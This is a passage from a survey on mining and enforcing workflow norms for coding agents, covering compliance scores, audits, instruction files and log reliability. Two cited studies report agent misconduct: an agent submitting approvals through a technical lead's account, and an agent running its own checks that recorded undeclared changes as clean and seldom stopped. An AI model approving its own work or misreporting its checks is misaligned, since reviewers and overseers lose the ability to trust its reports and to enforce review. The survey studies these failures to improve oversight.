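| open, CI | can no longer fail | undecided | undecided |
| open, CI, merge | satisfied | violated for good | satisfied |

A gate would block the merge until the agent got a review, while an audit would only report that the review was missing. The rule "CI before review" holds vacuously because there was no review. Only one of the four rules is therefore broken, and with equal weights the trace scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the team gives "review before merge" a weight of 3, the score falls to 1 − 3/6 = 0.50.

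AgentLTL's built-in "before" is false when either call is missing, whereas DECLARE's precedence rule is vacuously true when its trigger is missing. If "CI before review" used the built-in version, the missing review would count as two violations, and the equally weighted score would be 0.50 instead of 0.75.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that language models asked to judge traces directly become less accurate as the events move further apart and the number of rules grows. The paper's system uses a language model only to label events, then uses temporal logic to check their order. In this system, even small models matched or beat much stronger models that judged whole traces on their own.

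### What blocking did to compliance

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve types of multi-step task, with simple arithmetic tools. In one setting, the program only scored the finished trace. In another, it blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the strictest setting, it blocked violations and ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The average compliance scores were these:

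| Model | Scored only | Block and warn | Forced termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning improved compliance in five of the seven models and reduced it in the other two, which already complied best. Elkoussy and Perez describe forced termination as the worst setting for four of the seven, but the averages in the table show it was worst for three and best for Qwen3.5-397B. Ending a run prevents an agent from recovering after a mistake, and in real work it could leave an operation half-finished.

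Blocking a call with a warning is a compromise between a gate and an audit. The agent can override the rule only by repeating the call, which the log records along with the warning. An auditor could start with those cases. The models in the experiment rarely repeated a blocked call.

The compliance score can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with a reward based half on compliance and half on a combination of correct answers and closeness to a correct trace. On task types not seen in training, the model's accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. A team that did this with mined rules would again be using them to specify the agent's behavior, and the agent would learn the team's habits along with its norms.

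For each task in these experiments, the researchers derived AgentLTL's rules from the trace of a program that carried out the procedure correctly, not from developers' logs. A violation was therefore always a departure from the procedure the task required. Elkoussy and Perez expect domain experts to write the rules in real deployments, and note that following a harmful procedure perfectly does not make it safe.

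A gate is the better choice for a rule that has no legitimate exceptions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a gate on agents handling retail and airline requests, with rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". The gate checked each call while the model was still generating it, and made the model try again if the call broke a rule. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. People had written these rules too, whereas with a rule mined from a log, we can't assume that the exceptions were mistakes.

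### How many alerts to expect

The argument for audits depends on false alarms taking little time to check. A single false alarm does, but a hundred a month may not, and the rarer violations are, the larger the share of alerts that are false. Suppose that agents merge 1,000 pull requests in a month. In 10 of them, the agent skips a review that the team would have wanted. Of the other 990, a tenth go in without a review for legitimate reasons, such as an emergency or a corrected typo. The audit then produces 10 + 99 = 109 alerts, of which 9% are genuine. At ten minutes per alert, the auditor spends about 18 hours finding ten violations.

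More generally, if *p* is the share of merges that wrongly skip a review and *e* is the share of legitimate exceptions among the rest, the proportion of genuine alerts is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *e*).

This assumes that the audit catches every violation. For 1,000 merges it gives the following results:

| Legitimate exceptions (*e*) | Alerts with 10 violations | Genuine | Alerts with 1 violation | Genuine |
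|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 9% |
| 5% | 60 | 17% | 51 | 2% |
| 10% | 109 | 9% | 101 | 1% |
| 20% | 208 | 5% | 201 | 0.5% |

An auditor who finds only one real violation in a hundred alerts will probably stop reading them carefully. This problem gets worse as agents behave better, because legitimate exceptions to the norms still trigger alerts while violations become rarer.

The log a rule was mined from gives a first estimate of how many alerts the rule will produce. "Review before merge" held in 8 of the 10 pull requests in the example. An agent that followed the rule as often as that team did would break it in 200 of every 1,000 merges. Checking more rules produces more alerts. If ten unrelated rules each hold in 95% of traces, about 40% of traces will break at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

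The choice of support threshold therefore depends on how many alerts people can handle. Raising it to 0.85 would spare the auditor those 200 alerts, but only by dropping the rule about reviews.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns from an agent's normal runs the order in which it uses tools and which inputs lead to which actions. The program then marks unfamiliar sequences for investigation. In one test, on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, the program caught 96.3% of the abnormal runs when using the model that performed best, and 96.7% of its alerts were correct.

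These figures, and the overall accuracy of 96.5%, fit a test set in which half the runs were abnormal, and imply that the program wrongly flagged about 3.3% of normal runs. With the same error rates, if only 1% of 10,000 runs were abnormal, the program would catch about 96 of them and raise about 330 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in four would be correct.

### Recording the reason for an exception

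In the aerospace study, Zazworka and colleagues list possible reasons why the record shows no new checks after a change to a class that had already passed its tests and review. The programmer may have forgotten to repeat the checks, run out of time, found them too cumbersome, or decided that the change could not introduce a defect. The programmer may also have repeated them without updating the record, or the person responsible for testing may never have heard about the change. The version history looks the same in every case, but one case calls for a new test, another for a corrected record, and another for a less cumbersome process.

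The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) classifies detecting a departure and explaining it as separate tasks. A better rule language helps little with the explanation if the log lacks the necessary information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from recorded attacks on agents that even for detection, the contents of the trace matter as much as what the rules can express.

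An audit therefore needs a recorded reason for each exception. The four activity names in the ten-pull-request log don't provide these reasons. Suppose the team in the calculation above records a reason for 90% of its 99 legitimate exceptions, and the auditor sets those aside. About 10 unexplained exceptions and 10 violations remain, so alerts fall from 109 to about 20, and half of them are violations. The auditor could also check every tenth recorded reason, which would give them nine more cases to review.

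This works only if the reasons given for violations are true, and an agent can easily write a plausible false one. A reason is more trustworthy if it points to something that the agent did not create, such as an outage report that somebody opened before the merge. The log should also identify whoever allowed the exception. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology start-up that required a review by someone other than the author. Of the 263 merges after the start-up began to enforce this rule, 71 relied solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. A log containing only activity names would show a review before each of those 71 merges.

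Abdo and Brom's own study shows how an audit can fail when the agent runs it. They used Claude Code, a coding agent, on nine pieces of work in seven projects. After each block of tasks, the main agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found a change not declared in any completed task. It reported such changes in 11 of 247 checks. Most came from the researchers' requests during the work or from the software environment, so here too most alerts had innocent causes. The agent stopped in only four of the 11 cases, and it recorded some other undeclared changes as clean. Abdo and Brom identify the main agent, which both ran and judged its own checks, as the weak point of the workflow.

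Recorded reasons can also improve the rules. If the same explanation keeps coming up, such as an automatic library update, the auditor can add it as an exception, as the Maryland analysts did with Java interfaces. This leaves fewer, more informative alerts. But the rule is then no longer purely mined, because a person has decided what it should cover.

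## The case for rules that people write or confirm

When an auditor exempts automatic library updates from "review before merge", they add a clause that no program found in the log. According to the third position, rules consist largely of such clauses. On this view, a person has to state which work a rule covers, which exceptions it allows and what it is for, because past behaviour doesn't show any of this.

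Two of the ten pull requests in the invented log were merged without prior review. The team may want a colleague to review every change, in which case two people broke the rule. Or the rule may exempt emergency repairs, changes by senior developers, or changes of fewer than ten lines. The ten traces fit all of these rules. A larger log would help only if it also recorded emergencies, seniority and change size. Even then, a program could find only that unreviewed merges tend to be emergencies, not that the team allows them, whereas a maintainer could state the actual rule in one sentence.

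The purpose of a rule matters most in cases that nobody foresaw. In the opening example, developers post a plan under a bug report and wait for a colleague to agree. The traces look identical whether they do this to keep two people from fixing the same bug or to let somebody veto a bad design. Once a maintainer has assigned the bug to an agent, the agent could reasonably skip the wait if the purpose is to prevent duplicate work, but not if it is to allow a veto.

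### What developers write for agents

Many developers already keep rules for agents in a file at the top level of the repository. The two common names are AGENTS.md, an open format, and CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked for these files in 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories on 16 October 2026 and found at least one in 6,006 of them (26.3%). Among the 89 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks), the share was 59.6%.

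The median project's instructions are 818 words long. Language models split all the files into 341,852 statements and classified them. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and 17.6% were references such as commands and pointers to other documents.

For workflow, Zarzycki counts repositories instead of statements, and the census has no separate count of rules about order. The closest figures are these:

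| Content of the instructions | Share of repositories with instructions |
|---|---|
| At least one rule about workflow | 85.4% |
| A rule that applies at a particular moment in the workflow | 54.7% |
| A rule with an exception | 53.7% |
| A rule about verifying work before declaring it done | 49.7% |

About half of these projects have written down, in some form, the ordering norm "verify before you declare the work done". Another ordering norm, writing the test before the code, is much rarer and is required in 6.5% of the 2,586 files with rules about writing tests. These figures are rough, because the subject areas the models assigned matched a human reviewer's for only 43% to 50% of 60 statements.

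Ideally, people would explain each rule they write. Most repositories give a reason somewhere in these files, but 74.0% of individual directives have none. An agent that reads an unexplained "always do X before Y" learns little more than it would from the same rule mined from logs, although its operator can at least ask whoever wrote the rule.

People also did not necessarily write the text. About a third of the instruction sets (33.1%) contain traces of a generator, a tool or another project's text, or were first committed with a coding agent's signature. Of the sets, 81.8% were later edited, so somebody probably read most of them, but agents made some of those edits.

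*Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás, 2026) analysed 285 such files from 150 repositories where agents had submitted pull requests. Nearly all the repositories' files stated some norm, but only a minority covered when the agent should stop and consult a person, or which kinds of work it could do without approval. Readers of the specifications that PM4AA generated complained of the same gap, so writing the rules by hand doesn't by itself fix it.

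### Whether the files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on two sets of programming tasks. One set had 300 tasks from well-known Python projects without instruction files. The other had 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. The agents worked with no instruction file, with one generated by a language model, or with the developers' own file where one existed.

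| Instruction file | Tasks | Average change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 300 | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated | 138 | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 | +2.4% | 0.21 | at most +19% |

None of these changes in success is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), which gives some support for having people write them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of evidence on operating such agents, lists this study and Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) as null or conflicting results.

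The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the repository, such as unusual conventions.

The experiment supports written norms more than its success rates suggest. An agent succeeded if its code passed the tests, so it got no credit for respecting a team's customs. The experiment shows that a line in a file can change what an agent does, although an instruction to use a named tool is easier to follow than one to wait for a colleague.

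### How RepoNorm drafts a norm

Maintainers who lack the time to write rules could let a program draft them and then confirm the drafts. He and colleagues' system, RepoNorm, prepares such drafts before an agent starts on any task. It represents a norm as

*n* = (*r*, *s*, *c*, *e*),

where *r* is the rule, *s* is its scope (the files it governs), *c* is the condition under which it applies, and *e* is an exception, if there is one. This covers most of what an author should supply, apart from the reason.

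RepoNorm first extracts explicit norms. It collects documentation, configuration files and automated workflows, and a language model turns their statements into candidates. For example, a project's guide may say "For new tests, use pytest", a Python testing tool. The candidate has the rule "use pytest", the project's test folder as its scope, and "when adding new tests" as its condition. The program checks that the quotation is in the file, and a separate model check assesses whether the text also supports the scope and condition. A candidate that required pytest for all existing tests would fail this second check even if its quotation were accurate.

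The system also infers unwritten norms from conventions in the source code. He and colleagues illustrate this with Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. Two of its functions, "first" and "random", return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. From this, a model proposes that all functions of this type that reduce a sequence to a single value do the same.

The program then searches the code for counterexamples. The functions "last", "min" and "max" fit the proposal, but "sum" normally returns zero for an empty input, and "join" returns empty text. The proposal holds for five functions out of seven, which would pass PM4AA's threshold of 0.5. RepoNorm instead narrows the rule to functions that pick one element out of their input, which excludes "sum" and "join", and checks again. It also records that "min" and "max" share code, so their agreement isn't independent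 evidence.

The next step, verification, sorts every candidate rule into accepted, rejected or in need of review. The system accepts a candidate only if the current repository supports it and no conflicts remain unresolved. It rejects one only if current evidence contradicts the rule itself. If only the scope or a condition is doubtful, the candidate goes to review or gets one more revision.

When a question about a candidate remains open, RepoNorm can search the Git history. In the Jinja example, it could check whether the functions still handled empty input the same way after developers reorganised them. Evidence against the candidate leads to another check of the current code, but history alone can neither establish nor refute a norm. In workflow mining, by contrast, the recorded history both suggests the rule and provides the evidence for it. The comparison is loose because RepoNorm uses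 the history for past code edits, not sequences of reviews and merges.

### What RepoNorm achieved

He and colleagues tested the system on RepoNormBench, a set of 121 tasks from six Python projects. With help from language models, they compiled 160 norms relevant to these tasks and built automated checks for them. For example, Jinja's contribution guide requires every code change to include an entry in the changelog (a list of changes for users). One agent working without RepoNorm wrote a patch for Jinja that passed all 171 functional checks but had no changelog entry.

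Three models attempted every task with and without RepoNorm's norms. The contribution requirements in the table below cover tests, documentation, changelog entries, notes on changes inside the code, style and type annotations.

| Model | Contribution requirements met, without → with | Relative gain | Tasks passing all functional tests, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.82% → 49.19% | 45.44% | 59.50% → 68.60% |
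| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.15% → 43.39% | 34.94% | 44.63% → 52.07% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.28% → 33.28% | 31.64% | 30.58% → 36.36% |

The relative gains are large partly because the starting points were low. Even with RepoNorm, the best model met slightly less than half of the contribution requirements. The improvements in functional success were not statistically significant. Few patches passed all the functional tests and norm checks. DeepSeek's count rose from 4 to 10 of the 121 tasks, Qwen's from 3 to 6, and Gemini's from 1 to 2.

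When the agents instead received a repository description generated by a program called CodeWiki, compliance with contribution requirements rose by less than 3% for two models and fell by 9% for Qwen. This fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that general overviews of a repository don't help much. Agents apparently benefit more from being told what they must do.

By default, agents receive only the accepted norms. He and colleagues also had a language model review the undecided candidates and admit more of them. This produced a trade between correct norms and complete ones:

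| | Accepted norms only | After automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,990 | 6,277 |
| Correct entries in a sample (precision) | 86.00% | 75.17% |
| Relevant norms fully covered | 21.88% | 52.50% |
| Relevant norms at least partly covered | 39.38% | 78.13% |

If the samples are representative, the review more than doubled full coverage but raised the number of faulty entries from about 280 to about 1,560. Roughly 70% of the added entries were correct. Some of the faults may be harmless, because He and colleagues counted an entry as wrong if any part was inaccurate.

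RepoNorm has a web page where maintainers can accept or reject undecided candidates, but the coding experiments did not use it, so the study doesn't show whether human confirmation would keep the extra coverage without the extra mistakes. The 6,277 entries are spread over 14 versions of the six projects, or about 450 per version. At one minute per entry, a maintainer would need about seven and a half hours to read the entries for one version, plus time for the candidates that the automated reviewer had rejected.

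We also learn little about ordering norms from RepoNorm, because it mostly recovers what a change must contain. He and colleagues sort the 160 norms into eleven categories, such as documentation, compatibility and dependencies, and none is about the order of steps. Their checks examine the finished patch and how it runs, so a patch with suitable tests passes whether the agent wrote them first or last. The format can express a rule such as "get a colleague's agreement before writing code", but someone would need to check the agent's trace to see whether it complied.

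### When written rules and practice differ

One argument for mining logs instead is that written rules often don't describe what developers do. *Do as I Do, Not as I Say* (Elazhary, Storey and colleagues, 2019) compared the contribution guidelines of 53 busy GitHub projects with process maps mined from four weeks of events. About 68% of the projects diverged significantly from the process in their guidelines.

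A similar share of the projects described contributing as submitting pull requests. Yet in 52 of the 53, developers also committed changes directly to the main branch, with no linked pull request. These direct commits averaged 93%, with a median of 99%. According to the logs, developers also reopened closed issues in 51% of the projects and closed pull requests in 68%, but no guideline explained when or why to do so.

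The 93% figure may be too high. Elazhary and colleagues matched commits to pull requests through developers' references, but they rarely saw developers link such items, even where the guidelines required it. Some commits that appeared direct may therefore have gone through a pull request.

A second explanation is that the guidelines were meant for outsiders. Elazhary and colleagues acknowledge that such documents don't always apply to a project's core team, whose members may be entitled to commit directly. In that case the guideline and the log are both accurate but describe different people. An agent that copied the most frequent route in the log would give itself a maintainer's privileges. Someone has to decide whether to treat the agent as a maintainer or a newcomer, because that can't be determined from how often each route appears in the log.

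More recent evidence suggests that written guidance is fairly accurate about simple facts. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (Zheng, Zhou and Tan, 2026) presents a tool that revises contribution guidelines using evidence from the repository, including recurring requests in review comments. Across 94 projects, the tool found 1,537 passages in guidelines and related files with claims it could try to check. Of these, 1,239 agreed with the repository, only 37 contradicted it, and the results for the rest were inconclusive. But the claims were of eight types, such as file paths, issue labels and software licences, and none was about the order of steps, so this result doesn't answer Elazhary and colleagues.

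Omissions are a bigger problem. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 52% of projects lacked guidance in at least three of six categories. One of the common gaps was choosing a task, which includes coordinating with others before starting work. Guidelines therefore often leave out rules like the unwritten step in the opening example.

In a test on 20 projects, graduate students compared five versions of the guidelines: the original, Zheng and colleagues' revision, and three other machine-written versions. They preferred Zheng and colleagues' revision in 33 of 40 comparisons. The students could check the text against the repository but had never contributed to these projects. Their preference shows that the drafts were useful to newcomers, but it doesn't show that the maintainers would have endorsed them.

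Research on norms in open-source communities also supports the case for log mining. *Towards mining norms in open source software repositories* (Savarimuthu and Dam, 2014) examined compliance with norms in three Java projects. *Mining software repositories for social norms* (Dam, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) studied violations of coding conventions in three more, including ArgoUML, the diagramming tool from the early process-mining study. It argues that most norms in such communities are implicit and hidden in emails, discussions, bug reports and commit messages. *Externalization of Software Behavior by the Mining of Norms* (Avery, Dam and colleagues) likewise describes a lack of written knowledge that community members can easily find. Violations of coding conventions are only indirect evidence about workflow, but they suggest that a published rule is a poor guide to what developers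 actually do.

Developers may not know a convention well enough to write it down. *Automatic Detection of System-Specific Conventions Unknown to Developers* describes a project with its own convention for closing a data stream in place of Java's standard method. Six years after the convention was introduced, the project's developers still did not generally know about it. The paper also reports that developers rarely create rules specific to their own system, and proposes mining the change history to find such conventions automatically. These findings are a good reason to search the records for candidates, but someone still has to decide whether a convention that most of a team has never heard of should become a shared expectation.

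Frequent violations don't show that a rule is wrong, either. When a written rule and a log disagree, the document may be out of date, the developers may have been cutting corners, like the students in Hannover, or the rule may have an exception that nobody recorded. A conformance check can find these disagreements with little effort, but a maintainer has to settle them. In most of the projects that Elazhary and colleagues studied, the maintainer would first have to say whether an agent may commit directly to the main branch.

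## Whether the logs record the order in which developers worked

A maintainer settling a conflict between a written rule and a log needs to know whether the log is right. Missing links may have inflated Elazhary and colleagues' count of direct commits, and wrong timestamps can mislead an analyst just as badly. This problem affects all three positions, since even a team that only wants candidates for its written rules will waste time on a false order produced by a badly set clock.

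### Two dates for every commit

Git stores two times with each commit. The author date is when somebody first made the change, and the commit date is when somebody last recorded it in its present form. They are the same for a new commit and differ once somebody edits or moves it. Both normally come from the clock on the developer's computer, but users can also set them by hand, as *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data* (Flint, Chauhan and Dyer, 2022) points out.

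Each commit also stores a link to its parent, the earlier commit that it builds on. A commit can't be older than its parent, so if its date is earlier, at least one of the two dates is wrong. Flint and colleagues searched for such cases in GitHub projects in three programming languages:

| Language | Commits | Dated before a parent | Share | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 23.2 million | 13,611 | 0.06% | 7.9 hours |
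| Kotlin | 11.0 million | 2,635 | 0.02% | 2.7 hours |
| Python | 5.4 million | 12,275 | 0.23% | 11.1 hours |

Many of the gaps are shorter than a day, and Flint and colleagues tentatively attribute these to wrong time zones. Another 3,576 Java commits are dated 1 January 1970, the zero point of most computer clocks. Most of the commits with impossibly old dates came from a tool that copies projects into Git from Subversion, an older version-control system.

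These rates are low, but they cover only visibly impossible dates. Suppose the colleague in the opening example agrees to the plan at noon, and the developer commits the first code at two o'clock. If the developer's laptop clock is three hours slow, the log puts the code at eleven, an hour before the agreement, and an audit would wrongly report a violation. A search like Flint and colleagues' would miss the error because no commit is older than its parent. They also surveyed 290 papers that used time data, all from a conference on mining software repositories, and about two thirds mentioned no cleaning or filtering of the times.

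One remedy is to ignore the dates and follow the parent links, as *Library Adoption Dynamics in Software Teams* (2020) does. This works along a single line of development, but when two people work on separate branches, the links don't show who committed first. *GREPO* (2026), a benchmark for locating bugs, uses the longest path through a project's history as its timeline. This gives a consistent order but leaves out commits off the path.

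### Rebasing and squashing

Parent links are also misleading if somebody has rewritten the history, which developers routinely do to tidy their work before others see it. Rebasing reapplies a series of commits on top of a different commit and lets the developer reorder them. Squashing combines several commits into one.

Suppose a developer writes some code on Monday morning, a test for it in the afternoon, and a correction on Tuesday after a colleague's review. On Wednesday at nine, the developer cleans up the branch in one of two ways:

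| Version of the history | Order by parent links | Author dates | Commit dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | code, test, correction | Mon 10:00, Mon 14:00, Tue 11:00 | the same |
| Rebased, with the test moved to the front | test, code, correction | Mon 14:00, Mon 10:00, Tue 11:00 | Wed 09:00 for all three |
| Squashed instead | one commit | Mon 10:00 | Wed 09:00 |

After the rebase, the parent links make it look as if this developer writes tests first. The author dates still show the real order, but the commit dates don't. After the squash, the commit history no longer shows that a correction followed the review. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) describes this problem in copies of cryptocurrency projects. Their maintainers import fixes by rebasing, so the commit history doesn't show when each fix arrived.

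Estimates of how often people rewrite published history vary widely. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared successive copies of 111 million repositories in a public archive and found that 1.10% had lost at least one commit between two copies. This is a lower bound, because the archive copies each repository only occasionally and misses anything that people push and replace between copies.

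Mockus (2026), in *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, used a continuous record of GitHub's public events instead. The record doesn't mark force-pushes, which replace history on the server, so Mockus inferred them from breaks in the sequence of pushes. By this method, 25.47% of 78 million repositories had at least one force-push. Gaps in the record can cause similar breaks, so a safer figure is the 12.85% of repositories where a commit cut off by a break was also missing from a large independent collection. These commits made up 6.47% of the 1.1 billion that GitHub had announced.

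Where the rewriting happens matters more for norm mining. Rapaport and colleagues found 37.57% of the alterations on pull-request branches and 11.39% on main branches. In repositories with at least 100 stars, the shares were 56% and 1.8%. The sequence of changes on the main branch of a well-known project is therefore fairly stable. But a norm such as "write the test first" would show up inside the pull request, where developers rewrite most. Neither study could detect rewriting done before the first push.

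### What CI services keep

A CI service stamps each run with the server's own clock and links it to a commit, so its times are more trustworthy than commit dates. But runs can disappear, or can count as successful when nothing ran.

When a test fails for no obvious reason, developers often run it again on the same code. Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues (2026) studied GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, in *Stuck on Red?* and found that GitHub's interface for downloading data returns only the last attempt of each run. They had to request 204,106 earlier attempts separately. Without the earlier attempts, a failure followed by a successful rerun looks like a plain success, and the log can show events in the wrong order. Suppose the tests fail, a colleague reviews the change anyway, and the tests pass on a second attempt. A log with only the second attempt shows "review, CI", although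 the first CI result came before the review.

On Travis CI, an older service, restarting a build permanently overwrote its first result. Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI*, could detect restarts only by saving results as they appeared and checking later whether the start times had changed. They found that developers had restarted at least 1.72% of builds.

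Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, report that 3.2% of 4.9 million builds of Java projects were recorded as reruns. About two thirds of these were first-time contributors' builds, which GitHub holds until a maintainer approves them and then records as second attempts. Without those builds, the rate is about 1.1%. An analyst who treats every second attempt as a repeated test would mistake these approvals for retests, and so miss a step that a norm might require.

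A passing CI run after a failing one also doesn't show that anybody repaired the code. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues studied series of failing runs on projects' default branches, and 41.8% of these series ended without any change to the repository. In a sample of such cases, the most common causes were network problems and external services. The sequence "CI fails, CI passes" may therefore reflect a network outage rather than a developer's habit of fixing broken builds.

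GitHub lets skipped checks through as if they had passed, which makes them harder to notice. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, anyone with write access to a repository can also set the state of any status check. So a green status just before a merge doesn't prove that a test ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that passed a run even though one part had done neither of its two checks and another had done only six of its eight. The builds stayed green for two weeks. The solution was to add a third result, "unable to determine", to "pass" and "violate". Giving skipped runs their own activity name in an event log can serve a similar purpose.

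Old workflow runs also expire. According to GitHub's *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026), the service used to keep these records for more than 400 days, whatever retention period a project had chosen for its log files. GitHub says the chosen period, 90 days by default, applies to these records too from 1 October 2026. Commits and pull requests stay, so the older part of a project's event log will contain merges without any CI records.

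In the log of ten pull requests, "CI before merge" held in nine cases. Suppose the five oldest all followed the rule and their CI runs have since expired. The rule would then appear to hold in only four of the ten, as if the team usually merged untested code. To avoid this error, the analyst has to leave out merges from before the oldest surviving run or save the runs as they happen. Ge and Zhang saved runs this way, using a program that collected builds for eleven months.

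Repeating an old build doesn't recover the original times, which an ordering norm depends on. *Where did we fail?* (Fu, 2026) presents a system that reconstructed 91.8% of builds across 4,628 failing CI runs. The reproduced builds matched the originals closely enough for studying why a build failed, but they typically differed in timestamps and small changes of order.

CI logs don't record tests that developers run on their own computers. A developer who runs the whole test suite before every commit can have the same CI history as one who leaves all testing to the server. CI logs therefore provide no evidence for or against a norm of running the tests before committing.

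### What an issue tracker adds

Many of the steps a team expects its members to follow come before or after the coding. In *Process Mining from Jira Issues at a Large Company*, Coremans, Klomp and colleagues looked for these steps at Thermo Fisher Scientific, a maker of laboratory equipment. They studied nearly 15 months of data from Jira, an issue tracker, covering 24 teams that develop software for electron microscopes in 74 repositories. Their program works backwards through each issue's history to reconstruct its successive states from fields such as the status, the assignee and the release planned for the fix. It then draws a map of the states, coloured by the role of whoever made each change.

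The maps contain steps that are absent from version control, such as a board's decision to fix or reject a bug. In one team, bugs waited 17 days on average before somebody had investigated them, and a quality-assurance specialist usually closed them after testing. One team had no separate testing step for new features. Another started work on a feature only after assigning it to a release, which is a plausible ordering norm that no commit history would contain. Because the teams' workflows differed, an agent trained on the pooled log of all 24 teams might learn an order that none of them uses.

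Jira's server records when somebody updated an issue, which may be long after the work. Some teams updated their issues only at the daily stand-up meeting. Coremans and colleagues argue that this stretches all of a team's times equally, so durations remain comparable. But the recorded order can still be wrong. If a developer finishes a fix at three in the afternoon and marks the issue "in progress" and then "done" the next morning, the log puts the code before the start of the work.

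One team's features spent an average of four seconds "in progress" if they had no assignee or planned release, compared with ten days if they had both. Four seconds is too short to build a feature, so someone probably clicked through that status to reach the next one. Bots also changed statuses according to rules the teams had set, and these rules sometimes failed. An order that holds in nearly every issue may come from such a bot or from the sequence of buttons on the screen.

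### Why raw issue logs give tangled models

*Anvaya* (Juneja, Kundra and Sureka, 2015) mined bug reports for the Firefox browser. The 11,804 closed reports from 2013 contained 178,331 events of 81 types. More than a quarter of the events only added people to a report's mailing list or removed them, which is not really a step in fixing a bug.

A commercial tool produced a map from 1,615 of the bug traces. The map's complexity, calculated as the number of arrows minus the number of nodes plus two, was high at 143. Its fitness, the share of traces that the map can reproduce from start to finish, was only 0.017, or fewer than 30 traces. Fitness was low partly because the researchers displayed only 12.2% of the paths. Displaying all of them would have let the map reproduce every trace but made it unreadable.

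Juneja and colleagues then sorted the traces into six groups with similar sequences and drew a map for each. Average complexity fell by 40%. Fitness improved in four groups and worsened in two. Even the best map reproduced only about a fifth of its traces.

At Thermo Fisher, Coremans and colleagues cleaned the data more heavily. They removed duplicates, which reduced 26,109 issues to 14,739, then separated bugs from features and left out many automated messages. They also hid states and actions that occurred in fewer than 5% or 10% of a team's issues. The resulting maps are readable, but this last filter removes emergencies and other exceptions that a rule would have to allow for.

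Declarative constraints avoid some of this complexity, since an analyst can check the order of two of the 81 activities and ignore the rest. A program that tests every ordered pair still has to consider 81 × 80 = 6,480 precedence rules, many of which involve mailing lists. Before the mining starts, someone who knows the project has to decide which activities count as steps.

### Joining the records

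A norm such as "agree on a plan before writing code" spans two tools, so testing it requires a log that combines records from both. The Eindhoven audits of student projects used such a log, based on a framework that Poncin, Serebrenik and van den Brand proposed in 2011. Coremans and colleagues describe the framework as a way to analyse repositories with ProM, a process-mining tool. Combining records works only if people, times and cases match across the sources. One person may have different names in Git and the issue tracker, and a commit date from a laptop has to be compared with a comment date from a server.

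When logs are combined, cases are the hardest part to match. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) linked Mozilla's commits to bug reports by searching the commit messages for an issue number. This worked for 330,078 of 396,180 commits, or 83%. In a combined log, the other 17% look like work that had no related issue. Developers at Thermo Fisher began putting issue numbers in their commits only in early 2021, so the study of their logs starts then.

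Even merges can be missing from the logs. Kalliamvakou, Gousios and colleagues, in *An in-depth study of the promises and perils of mining GitHub*, found that almost 40% of pull requests had been merged but did not appear as merged. This can happen when a maintainer copies the commits into the main branch by hand. The figure is about a decade old, and the share may be different in a project that requires everyone to use GitHub's merge button.

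The choice of case can change the result even when the log contains every event with the correct date. Suppose a developer posts a plan under an issue and a colleague agrees. The developer then opens two pull requests for the plan, each with one commit that passes CI. The colleague reviews the first pull request, and the developer merges both.

| Case | Traces | "Review before merge" | "Agreement before pull request" |
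|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | plan, agree, open, open, review, merge, merge | satisfied | satisfied |
| Pull request | open, review, merge; and open, merge | broken in one of two | can't be checked |
| Commit | commit, CI; and commit, CI | can't be checked | can't be checked |

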